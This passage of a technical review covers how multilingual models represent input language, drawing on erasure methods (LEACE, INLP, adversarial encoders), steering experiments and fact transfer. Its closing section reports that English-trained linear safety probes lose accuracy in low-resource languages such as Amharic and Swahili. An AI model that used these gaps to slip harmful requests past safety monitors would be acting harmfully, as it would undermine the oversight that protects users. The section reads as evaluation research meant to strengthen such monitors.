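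The two language-based methods captured only part of the difference between translations. At the middle layer where MEAN-SVD captured least, its top ten directions accounted for 24% to 45% of the squared distance between MGSM translations, depending on the model, and DIFFPCA's top ten accounted for 30% to 46%. For two of the models, the control without labels captured more than MEAN-SVD. Much of what these methods find may therefore be directions in which the vectors vary a lot, whatever the reason.

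The table shows the accuracy of frozen probes after Punglia and colleagues removed ten directions from one middle layer of each model. Guessing would score about 9%, and every probe scored 100% before the edit. The last column shows the lowest accuracy of any retrained probe across all the layers, numbers of directions and edit strengths they tried.

| Model | MEAN-SVD, frozen | DIFFPCA, frozen | No labels, frozen | Random, frozen | Lowest retrained |
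| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.71% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.85% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.93% |

Frozen probes failed badly on three of the models, but retrained probes always recovered the language. On Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, removing the directions found without labels lowered the frozen probes' accuracy the most, so a frozen probe's failure isn't good evidence that the removed directions were specific to language. Removing more directions doesn't necessarily lower a frozen probe's accuracy further. On R1-Distill-7B, accuracy was 92.5% after the removal of ten DIFFPCA directions and 99.5% after the removal of 100.

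Some of the edits removed only a fraction of the component in the subspace. In principle, a retrained probe should always still be able to recover the language after these edits, because they are reversible. If an edit halves the component, for example, the new probe can double the corresponding weight.

The success of retrained probes after full removal is more surprising. With 11 languages, ten MEAN-SVD directions cover every difference between the average vectors on MATH. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, a linear probe fitted to the edited MATH vectors should learn nothing about the language. But Punglia and colleagues trained and tested their probes on MGSM, where the averages almost certainly differ in additional directions, because the problems are easier and the translations are professional. Their result is therefore strong evidence that a subspace estimated on one collection doesn't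 erase the language from another. It is weaker evidence about whether a projection fitted to MGSM itself would work.

### What the edit did to the answers

Punglia and colleagues also tested an earlier proposal that weakening the language component helps models reason in other languages. They tried 37 versions of the edit with Qwen2.5-7B on MGSM. Each version weakened the component in layers 10 to 19 and strengthened it in layers 20 to 27, which are closer to the output. The edits applied only to the prompt's tokens, not to those the model generated.

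| Edit | Correct answer | Right language | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten MEAN-SVD directions, reduced strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One MEAN-SVD direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-direction edit produced the highest accuracy of the 37 versions, but about a fifth of its answers were no longer in the language of the question. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell by almost nine percentage points.

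The one-direction edit raised that share by 1.6 points. This gain needs confirmation on new problems, because the researchers picked the best of 37 versions using the same 250 problems they report results on. Only three versions beat the unedited model on this measure. The 512-token limit also cut off 79% of the unedited model's answers in Telugu, so some differences in accuracy may reflect shorter answers rather than better reasoning.

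Changing the prompt had a similar effect without editing the vectors. Punglia and colleagues left each question in its original language but replaced the worked examples and the answer cue with Chinese ones. Averaged over nine languages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. An accuracy gain after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the language component was interfering with reasoning, since the edit may just push the model towards a language in which it does better.

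### New texts and new languages

LEACE has the same limitation as the projections, because its guarantee depends on the averages in the data used to fit it. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues encountered this limitation in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), which develops a method to align the token vectors of translations. The method uses LEACE to split each vector into a language part and a remainder, aligns the remainders, and then adds the language part back.

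*Recovering the Input Language from Supposedly Language-Invariant Representations with a Linear Probe* fits LEACE to sentence vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, using 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages from two translation datasets. It then tests the erasure by training new linear probes on the edited vectors of sentences from FLORES+, a separate dataset.

- For the 12 languages used to fit LEACE, the new probes' accuracy fell clearly but stayed at around 50% to 80%. Guessing among 12 languages would score about 8%.
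- For six other languages (German, Turkish, Dutch, Ukrainian, Indonesian and Swahili), accuracy stayed at almost 100%.

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest two reasons for the first result. The text they used to fit LEACE came from different sources than FLORES+, and the probes may have overfitted to a limited number of samples. The change of source is the more convincing explanation, since overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new sentences. The second result is expected from the theorem, because equalising the averages of 12 languages removes at most 11 directions, and removing those need not make the German and Dutch averages coincide.

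The edit still had a large effect on similarity. In Llama 3.1 8B, translations had more similar vectors after the edit, on average, than different sentences in the same language did. The edited vectors were therefore close to structural invariance, but a linear probe could still identify the language much of the time.

An eraser can also become outdated when the model changes. After Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they refitted LEACE at the layer they were aligning and found that its directions had rotated by an average of 40 degrees. Anyone who trains a model further after fitting an eraser should therefore refit it and test it again with new probes.

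### What linear erasure leaves

Even a perfect linear eraser can leave the language easy to identify, because two languages' vectors can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose each vector is a single normally distributed number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in English and 2 in Spanish. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from this number. A quadratic probe can use its square, which tends to be larger in Spanish. The best rule is to guess Spanish when the number is more than about 1.36 away from zero and English otherwise, which is right 66% of the time.

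With 20 independent numbers of this kind, the quadratic probe adds up their squares and is right 98% of the time. A linear classifier is right at most 58% of the time, even with a threshold set by hand. Extra numbers don't help it, because any weighted sum of them still has an average of 0 in both languages and is still twice as spread out in Spanish.

In *Null It Out*, 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting whether a word was male- or female-biased from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer could still predict this with 85.0% accuracy.

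Rescaling each language to the same variance would erase the language signal in the example with two standard deviations. It wouldn't help in the earlier example, where the product of two signs determines the language, because each coordinate there already has the same average and variance in every language.

The theorem about averages extends to polynomial probes. A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer list of numbers, which includes every square and every product of two coordinates. It fails if and only if every number on that list has the same average in all languages. As the probe's degree rises, this condition approaches informational invariance, in which all languages have the same distribution.

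Applying LEACE to the longer list doesn't solve the problem, because the edited list usually won't correspond to any actual vector. A number's square can't change independently of the number. Belrose and colleagues report a related problem with earlier nonlinear methods based on kernels, which are functions that compare vectors through implicit lists of this sort. An eraser fitted with one kernel did not generalise well to others.

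### Linear classifiers in sequence

Linear erasure may not be enough even if everything after the edit is linear (for example, a single linear layer that makes the final prediction), though researchers sometimes argue that it is. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that it can fail even for a simple classifier that chooses among several classes.

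In the example with the product of signs, English occupies two opposite quadrants of the plane and Spanish the other two. A linear layer with four outputs can give each quadrant its own class by using the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) and choosing the highest score. The chosen class then determines the language. Choosing the highest of these linear scores is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that such a classifier exists whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one language.

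They also prove that when the erased attribute and the final prediction each have only two values, the prediction can't leak more than the erased vectors do. But the proof uses a simplified family of classifiers that can output only two probability values, which makes its starting assumption stricter than LEACE's. In the example with four quadrants, the averages are equal, so LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. But a single line can separate one English quadrant from the other three, and a two-class prediction based on that line reveals something about the language.

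The layers of a language model also contain nonlinear steps, so if researchers apply LEACE at only one layer, later layers could in principle turn the remaining nonlinear signal back into a linear one. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase a concept at every layer when they want to remove it from the whole model. They fit the erasers from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the vectors that the next layer receives.

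### Training an encoder to hide the language

Instead of editing finished vectors, developers can train an encoder to hide an attribute. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The adversary minimises its own loss, L_adv, while the encoder and the main task's classifier minimise

L_task − λ L_adv,

so the encoder benefits when the adversary does badly. The number λ sets how much this matters relative to the main task. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary handles both goals in a single training run. It passes vectors forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients that flow back to the encoder by −λ.

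Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this approach on tweets. In one experiment, the main task was to predict sentiment, and the attribute to hide was the tweet's dialect, African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the author's race. Predicting dialect is close to predicting language, because the labels come partly from the tweet's words. The data was balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

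After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about what guessing would give. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. A classifier had scored 64.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training removed some of the signal but far from all of it. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers scored between 57.3% and 63.1%.

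Stronger adversaries did not help consistently. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train. New classifiers could also recover the attribute from the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to remove the attribute from those tweets.

The most likely explanation is similar to the one for frozen probes. The encoder changes throughout training, and at each step it only has to defeat the current adversary, which learned from slightly older vectors. A new classifier trains on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg point out that earlier work used adversarial training to remove language or domain information, mostly to improve performance on other tasks, and did not directly test how much of the information remained.

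### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. An eraser probably has to find the information before it can remove it. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the language in encrypted form, making it infeasible to find.

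Recent methods are designed to work well on real data without such a general guarantee. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, not only their averages. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Removing even a few made the attribute much harder to recover, but strong erasure often required removing many. Beyond a certain point, removing more dimensions improved erasure little and made the vectors considerably less useful for other tasks.

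Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information disappears. They report better trade-offs between erasing the attribute and keeping useful information than earlier methods achieved. Erasure also removed less useful information from the vectors of more capable models, which separate different kinds of information more cleanly. If this holds for language identity, erasing it could remove less useful information as multilingual models improve, although the paper concerns attributes such as social and demographic factors.

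No erasure method can avoid losing some other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information with the attribute and derives an upper bound on how much other information can survive. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) illustrates this loss with three content variables, only one of which depends on the attribute. As that dependence grew stronger, the paper's method kept classifiers at chance and preserved the other two variables almost perfectly, but it lost more and more of the dependent variable.

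For language, the third variable is subject matter. In the collection where English texts are mostly about football and Spanish texts mostly about cooking, LEACE would give every text from the topic encoder the same value. This would delete the topic, even though the original vectors contained no information about the language beyond the topic.

One remedy is to require erasure only within groups that share the same content. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this conditional requirement from the usual global one. *Null It Out* applies a version of it by training each round's classifier on people in a single profession. Fitting LEACE to parallel sentences has a similar effect. On those sentences, the topic encoder's average vector is already the same for every language, so LEACE would leave its vectors unchanged.

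## Does the remaining signal change what a model does?

The remaining signal can change the output of models that generate text: shifting the vectors along a language direction switches the output language. In encoders that match captions with images, removing the linear language signal hardly changes the results, even for languages in which the encoders do badly. These findings are compatible because a model has to select an output language to generate text but not to match a caption with an image.

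### Readable, used, or at fault

A successful probe shows only that the input language can be read from the vectors. Showing that the model uses this signal, or that the signal causes a particular failure, requires an intervention on the vectors.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The language is readable | Train a probe and test it on new sentences | Accuracy clearly above chance |
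| The model uses it | Change the language component, then run the rest of the model | The output changes more than after a random edit of the same size |
| It causes a given failure | Remove the component in cases where the model fails | The failure shrinks more than after removing random directions |

The comparison with random edits is essential because any large enough edit disrupts a network. A signal that a probe can read may also have no visible effect on the output. For example, adding SONAR's English–Spanish offset to a vector did not change the decoder's text. A model could also use the language signal to choose its words but do badly in Swahili for another reason, such as too little Swahili training text.

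Interventions can mislead too. If a model stores the input language in several places, removing one copy may not change the output even though the model relies on the others. Pushing a vector far outside its usual range along some direction may change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### Erasing the language from caption embeddings

In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues tested whether the language signal causes encoders to do worse in low-resource languages. They studied MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, two encoders that place images and captions in a shared space. Given one of 1,000 images, the encoder has to rank that image's caption above all the others. MetaCLIP-2 succeeds 78.1% of the time on average in six high-resource languages, including English and French, but only 44.1% of the time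 in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. For SigLIP-2, the averages are 63.3% and 21.7%.

The language signal could plausibly have been hurting retrieval. Probes for 13 languages reached 99.8% on MetaCLIP-2 and 99.7% on SigLIP-2. Averaging a caption's embeddings across the six high-resource languages raised MetaCLIP-2's retrieval from 78.1% to 95.5%. If averaging helps by cancelling the language component, erasing that component should help too.

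Han and colleagues erased the remaining signal with LEACE, which gives every language the same average vector, and compared the result with that of removing 12 random directions. The table shows the percentage of images for which the right caption ranked first.

| Edit | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
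| None | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| LEACE | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 random directions removed | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

After LEACE, language classifiers fell to 3–5% accuracy, below the 7.7% expected by chance, but retrieval changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as after the random removal. Removing 128 directions with INLP gave a similar result. The language classifier's accuracy was then 47% on MetaCLIP-2 and 50% on SigLIP-2. MetaCLIP-2's low-resource retrieval was 43.8% after INLP, and removing 128 random directions lowered it further, to 40.9%.

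The erasure was probably incomplete. On balanced data, a classifier whose guesses were unrelated to language would score 7.7%, so a score of 3–5% suggests that the edited vectors still differ by language in a way that misleads the classifier. Han and colleagues fitted LEACE to captions from one image collection and tested on captions from another, and they attribute the low scores to this change. Even so, if the language signal had been causing the poor retrieval, removing most of it should have helped.

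A constant offset shouldn't matter here anyway, because all the candidates are in one language, as in xsim. If v is an image's vector and u is the offset shared by all Swahili captions, the offset adds the same amount, v · u, to every caption's score. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the caption's vector, so a small effect is possible. The offset could matter more in the opposite task, choosing an image for a Swahili caption, because v · u differs between images. The erasure results above are for choosing a caption, so they are weaker evidence about choosing an image.

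### Locating the retrieval failure

If the language signal in the final embedding isn't causing the problem, something earlier in the encoder probably is. Han and colleagues looked for it by replacing a single vector partway through the network. Each encoder builds its caption embedding from the vector of one token at the end of the input. The researchers ran an image's English caption through the encoder and saved this token's vector three blocks (transformer layers) before the final projection. They then ran the Swahili caption of the same image, swapped in the English vector at that point, and let the last three blocks run as usual.

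In MetaCLIP-2, Swahili retrieval rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, nearly matching the 69.4% for English captions. The next table gives the averages for all five low-resource languages, along with two controls.

| Vector swapped in | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.1% | 21.7% |
| English caption of the same image | 73.4% | 66.6% |
| English caption of a different image | 7.7% | 5.2% |
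| Random numbers, same vector length | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Inserting random numbers didn't help, so disturbing the network isn't enough by itself. Inserting a vector from the English caption of a different image didn't help either, so the vector has to carry the right content. Replacing a token in the middle of the caption instead raised MetaCLIP-2's average by only 5.5 points. The inserted vector doesn't have to be English. A French one brought Swahili to 78.7%, and the average of the vectors for the six high-resource languages brought it to 88.0%.

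These controls don't rule out that the swap simply amounts to searching with the English caption instead of the Swahili one, since the token's vector may already summarise most of the caption by that depth. This would explain why Swahili reaches the English score and why a caption of the wrong image ruins retrieval. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a swap at the last block would amount to this, and they left three blocks in between to avoid it. Swapping the vector much earlier, after about four blocks, raised MetaCLIP-2's average by only 1.4 points. The experiment therefore shows that the last three blocks work well when they receive a good summary, and that the encoder fails to build one from Swahili.

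A second intervention supports this without needing an English caption for every test. Han and colleagues retrained the first four blocks of MetaCLIP-2 and the first three of SigLIP-2 on translated captions, and left the rest of each encoder frozen. Average retrieval for low-resource languages rose to 53.7% in MetaCLIP-2 and 38.8% in SigLIP-2. A small neural network could still identify the caption's language from the improved embeddings 87% of the time in MetaCLIP-2 and 95% in SigLIP-2.

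It is unclear why the encoders build worse summaries in some languages. Languages with less text on the web tend to be farther from English after the early blocks (rank correlation −0.88 for MetaCLIP-2). But the correlation covers only ten languages, which also differ in the quality of their text and in how the tokenizer splits it.

It is also unclear whether nonlinear language information affects what a model does. Han and colleagues used adversarial training to fit a nonlinear eraser, but a newly trained classifier still identified the language 97.5% of the time in MetaCLIP-2 and 98.2% in SigLIP-2. The eraser also lowered MetaCLIP-2's low-resource retrieval from 44.1% to 27.3%. It may have added noise or otherwise distorted the vectors, or nonlinear language information may be entangled with the content that retrieval needs. Noise or distortion seems likelier, because retrieval fell sharply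 even though the eraser removed hardly any language information.

### Steering the language of the output

Srivastav found a much larger effect in models that write text. *Steering the Language Axis* covers seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, and roughly 1.32 million generated texts. To find a language axis, Srivastav recorded the last token's vector at each layer for thousands of parallel sentences, then applied PCA. The axis is whichever of the top 150 components best separates the two languages.

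Steering then adds a multiple of this axis to the model's vectors while it runs:

h′ = h + α Δ d,

where h is the original vector, d is the axis (a vector of length 1), Δ is the average gap between the two languages along it, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the push equals the natural gap between the languages.

At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing along the language axis from English towards Chinese with α = 5, five times the natural gap, produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. A random push of the same size produced 2.7%. Pushing from Chinese towards English cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without any edit. The random pushes rule out general disruption as the explanation. α = 5 is a strong push, but α = 2 was enough to cut the share to 0.3% in the switch to English.

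Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share a script, and between Chinese and Spanish. The most effective layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction. In all eight comparisons that involved English, steering towards English succeeded over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the generations steered towards English were in the target language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese.

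Text with a high share of Chinese characters isn't necessarily usable. Strong pushes in the last quarter of the network often made models repeat themselves. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, a moderate push made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Much of the loss came from badly formatted answers, since accuracy was 92.5% among the 174 responses with a valid answer. A strong push produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

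Srivastav also removed the axis by moving every vector to the same midpoint along it. While Qwen 3.5-2B was writing Chinese, removing the axis at an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters near the original 89%, but removing it at layer 24, the last one, reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English when the model lacks a clear signal, and doesn't claim that the axis is strictly necessary. A plausible explanation for the small effect in earlier layers is that other directions still carry the language, and later layers can read it from them.

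This result is also hard to connect to the probe results because the axis could represent the language the model is about to write rather than the language it has read. The two languages are the same in the sentences used to find the axis. An English prompt that asks for an answer in Chinese would separate them.

### An earlier test on masked words

Steering experiments of this kind predate the current models. Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, worked with mBERT and XLM-R, which predict missing words. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish tokens of two languages, then used the classifiers' directions to push a missing word's last-layer vector towards one language. For "I ate a …", with "cherry" missing, they checked whether a push towards Spanish raised the probability of "cereza", the Spanish for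 cherry.

Pushing a sentence towards another language made that language's words more likely in 98% of cases in mBERT and 92% in XLM-R. Words in the original language became less likely, while the probability of words in a third language changed much less. The third language acts as a control, like Srivastav's random pushes, because a general disturbance would have affected all the languages.

The push did not translate the missing word. "Cereza" (cherry) gained no more than a random Spanish word such as "lapiz" (pencil). In one English sentence about a cat, the top predictions changed from words like "friend" and "house" to a mixture that included "la", "del" and "más", which are common in Spanish text. The direction therefore seems to control which language's words the model favours, largely independently of their meaning.

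Srinivasan and colleagues needed about 32 rounds of INLP to reduce the classifiers to chance, after which XLM-R's predictions were gibberish. They stopped after four rounds in their main experiment, so some language information remained. The gibberish is hard to interpret without a matching removal of random directions. By contrast, the caption encoders' retrieval barely changed after INLP removed 128 directions.

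### Why writing depends on the language and matching doesn't

A text generator has to choose between words that mean the same thing. With w for a token's output vector and h for the current vector, the model's preference for "gato" over "cat" is

(w_gato − w_cat) · h.

If h contained only the meaning "cat" and nothing about the language along this direction, the model could not choose the Spanish word in Spanish text and the English word in English text. Marinov and colleagues estimated their language directions by averaging the differences between the output vectors of such word pairs. Changing h along a language direction near the output should therefore change the model's words. This happened when Punglia and colleagues removed ten language directions, and about a fifth of the answers came out in the wrong language.

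In the caption test, the shared offset cancels out of the comparison. It would not cancel if the search covered captions in several languages, because v · u could then favour one language over another. SONAR's decoder generates text, but it receives the output language as a separate instruction, so its output need not depend on the offset in the sentence vector.

The experiments also used different interventions. Han and colleagues removed the signal, while both Srivastav and Srinivasan's team got their most striking results by pushing it to unusual values. When Srivastav removed the axis in the early and middle layers, the output barely changed either.

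### When a fact learned in one language doesn't reach another

Language models sometimes get a fact right in the language in which they learned it but wrong in another. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* by changing the training data instead of editing a finished model. They trained small transformers, typically with about 2 million parameters, on facts about where and when invented people were born and died. The facts appeared in two synthetic languages made of random sentence templates. Names, cities and years were the same in both.

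Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models recalled more than 99% of facts when tested in the language of training. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data.

Accuracy in the other language closely followed how similar the two versions of a fact were inside the model. Blum and colleagues define a unification score as

average similarity across languages / average similarity within a language,

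where both averages compare different sentences that express the same fact. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than rephrasing the sentence. Across training runs, the score's correlation with cross-language accuracy was 0.97. Models that later transferred badly went through an early phase in which sentences resembled each other by language more than by content.

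Two properties of the data affected whether this happened. The first is informativeness, or how much the language helps predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that hasn't yet learned any facts can improve its predictions by using the language of the text. To test the effect of informativeness, the researchers added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, they assigned each fact to a language so that each city and year became as common in one language as in the other. In the other copy, they made the existing imbalance worse. Transfer was consistently worst with the imbalanced copy, and balancing improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages.

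Extractability is how easily the model can distinguish the languages. With one token per word and no shared words, almost any token outside the names and answers identifies the language. Blum and colleagues made the languages harder to distinguish by splitting the text into characters. They then made them easier to distinguish again by writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case, keeping the tokenizer and facts the same. Transfer was best when both languages were in lower case.

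This is good evidence that these properties of the data cause the failure in small models, because the researchers changed them directly. It is only indirect evidence about the language signal, since nobody removed that signal from a trained model to see whether the missing facts came back. If a model has stored a fact in a form it can retrieve in only one language, removing the signal after training might not let it retrieve the fact in the other.

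A probe could also detect a language feature left over from earlier in training. During training on imbalanced data, the share of variance explained by language rose quickly and then shrank, but Blum and colleagues report that the language feature persisted after the models had learned the facts and no longer needed it.

The synthetic languages have no grammar, and recalling the facts takes only one step. For large models, the evidence is correlational. Across four open-weight models, answers in languages that shared more tokens with English were more consistent with the English answers, with an average correlation of 0.69. This fits the idea that models share more knowledge between languages that are harder to tell apart, but related languages have much else in common that could explain the correlation.

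### Do safety classifiers work in a new language?

Some safety classifiers are linear probes that use a language model's activations to flag harmful or high-stakes requests. They are often trained on English examples. Whether they work in another language depends on how that language changes the one score they compute, w · z, where z is the activation vector and w is the classifier's weight vector.

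If a new language only adds an offset u to every vector, every score shifts by w · u, where w is the classifier's weight vector. The classifier still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but a threshold set on English may flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests points in another direction in the new language, the ranking gets worse. A language probe can detect u but doesn't measure how much of it lies along w. A general measure of alignment averages over many directions, so it can be high even when the languages align badly along w.

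Direct tests have given very different results. In a five-week project for an AI safety sprint in January 2026, Wiryadi translated the test sets for probes that detect high-stakes conversations into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining them. Mean AUROC fell from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B. The probes lost far more, 6–13%, when moved from the synthetic conversations they were trained on to more natural ones. AUROC measures only how the probes rank conversations, so translation could have shifted the scores enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable without lowering AUROC.

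Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a much bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For English, they computed a refusal direction r, the average vector of unsafe prompts minus that of safe ones. They computed the same difference s for each other language and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

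retained share = (r · s) / (r · r).

The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Oppong and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The tokenizers break some of these languages into many small pieces, which may distort the vectors, and the models had no explicit safety training in those languages.

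The two results are hard to compare because a low retained share doesn't always mean a low AUROC. Suppose the mean scores of harmful and harmless English prompts differ by 10 along r, and Amharic retains 10% of that gap, or 1. If the scores within each Amharic group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUROC is still about 0.99. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.64. Oppong and colleagues also applied an English-trained probe directly, and it sometimes gave high scores to unsafe Swahili prompts in Mistral, where the retained share was negative.

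In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes only on English and measured their AUROC directly in nine languages. They found that the result depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. The easy test used ordinary instructions that bore little resemblance to the harmful prompts. The hard test used XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones.

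| Language | Easy test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Aya-Expanse-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The English probe seems to work in every language on the easy test, but on the hard test it is barely better than chance in Amharic. In Qwen2.5-7B, its Amharic score is 0.977 on the easy test and 0.561 on the hard test, and a single alignment score for Amharic couldn't have predicted both. The easy test also has shortcuts, since prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.688 there and only 0.534 on the hard test.

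Translation errors may account for some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small version of NLLB, then translated them back and measured how much of the original English survived. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, but Telugu's AUROC fell by 0.208 between the two tests, compared with 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. This is some evidence against translation errors as the explanation, but the check measures overlapping characters, and a translation can keep most of the wording but lose the detail that made a request safe. The paper also describes both XSTest groups as safe in one passage, presumably by mistake. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of scarce training data from that of splitting words into many tokens because they had only nine languages to compare.

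These results help reconcile the Indonesian and African findings. Indonesian has far more text online than Amharic or Twi, so a small drop like the one for Vietnamese is plausible. The Indonesian test also didn't isolate safe requests that sound dangerous, so it can't show how the probes would handle them.

Part of the problem may be that models represent harmful requests differently in each language, even where harmfulness remains detectable. *Minionese* (2026) reports that linear probes could detect harmfulness in all languages except those with the least data. But the harmfulness directions were 40 to 65 degrees apart even among the best-resourced languages, and nearly perpendicular for the least-resourced. A probe trained in the target language could therefore work where one trained in English fails.

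However, training one probe on many languages does not reliably fix the problem. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a harmfulness probe on 6,000 examples in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Its AUROC on a multilingual test fell by an average of 0.006 across four model families. It rose by 0.033 on Mistral and fell on the other three.
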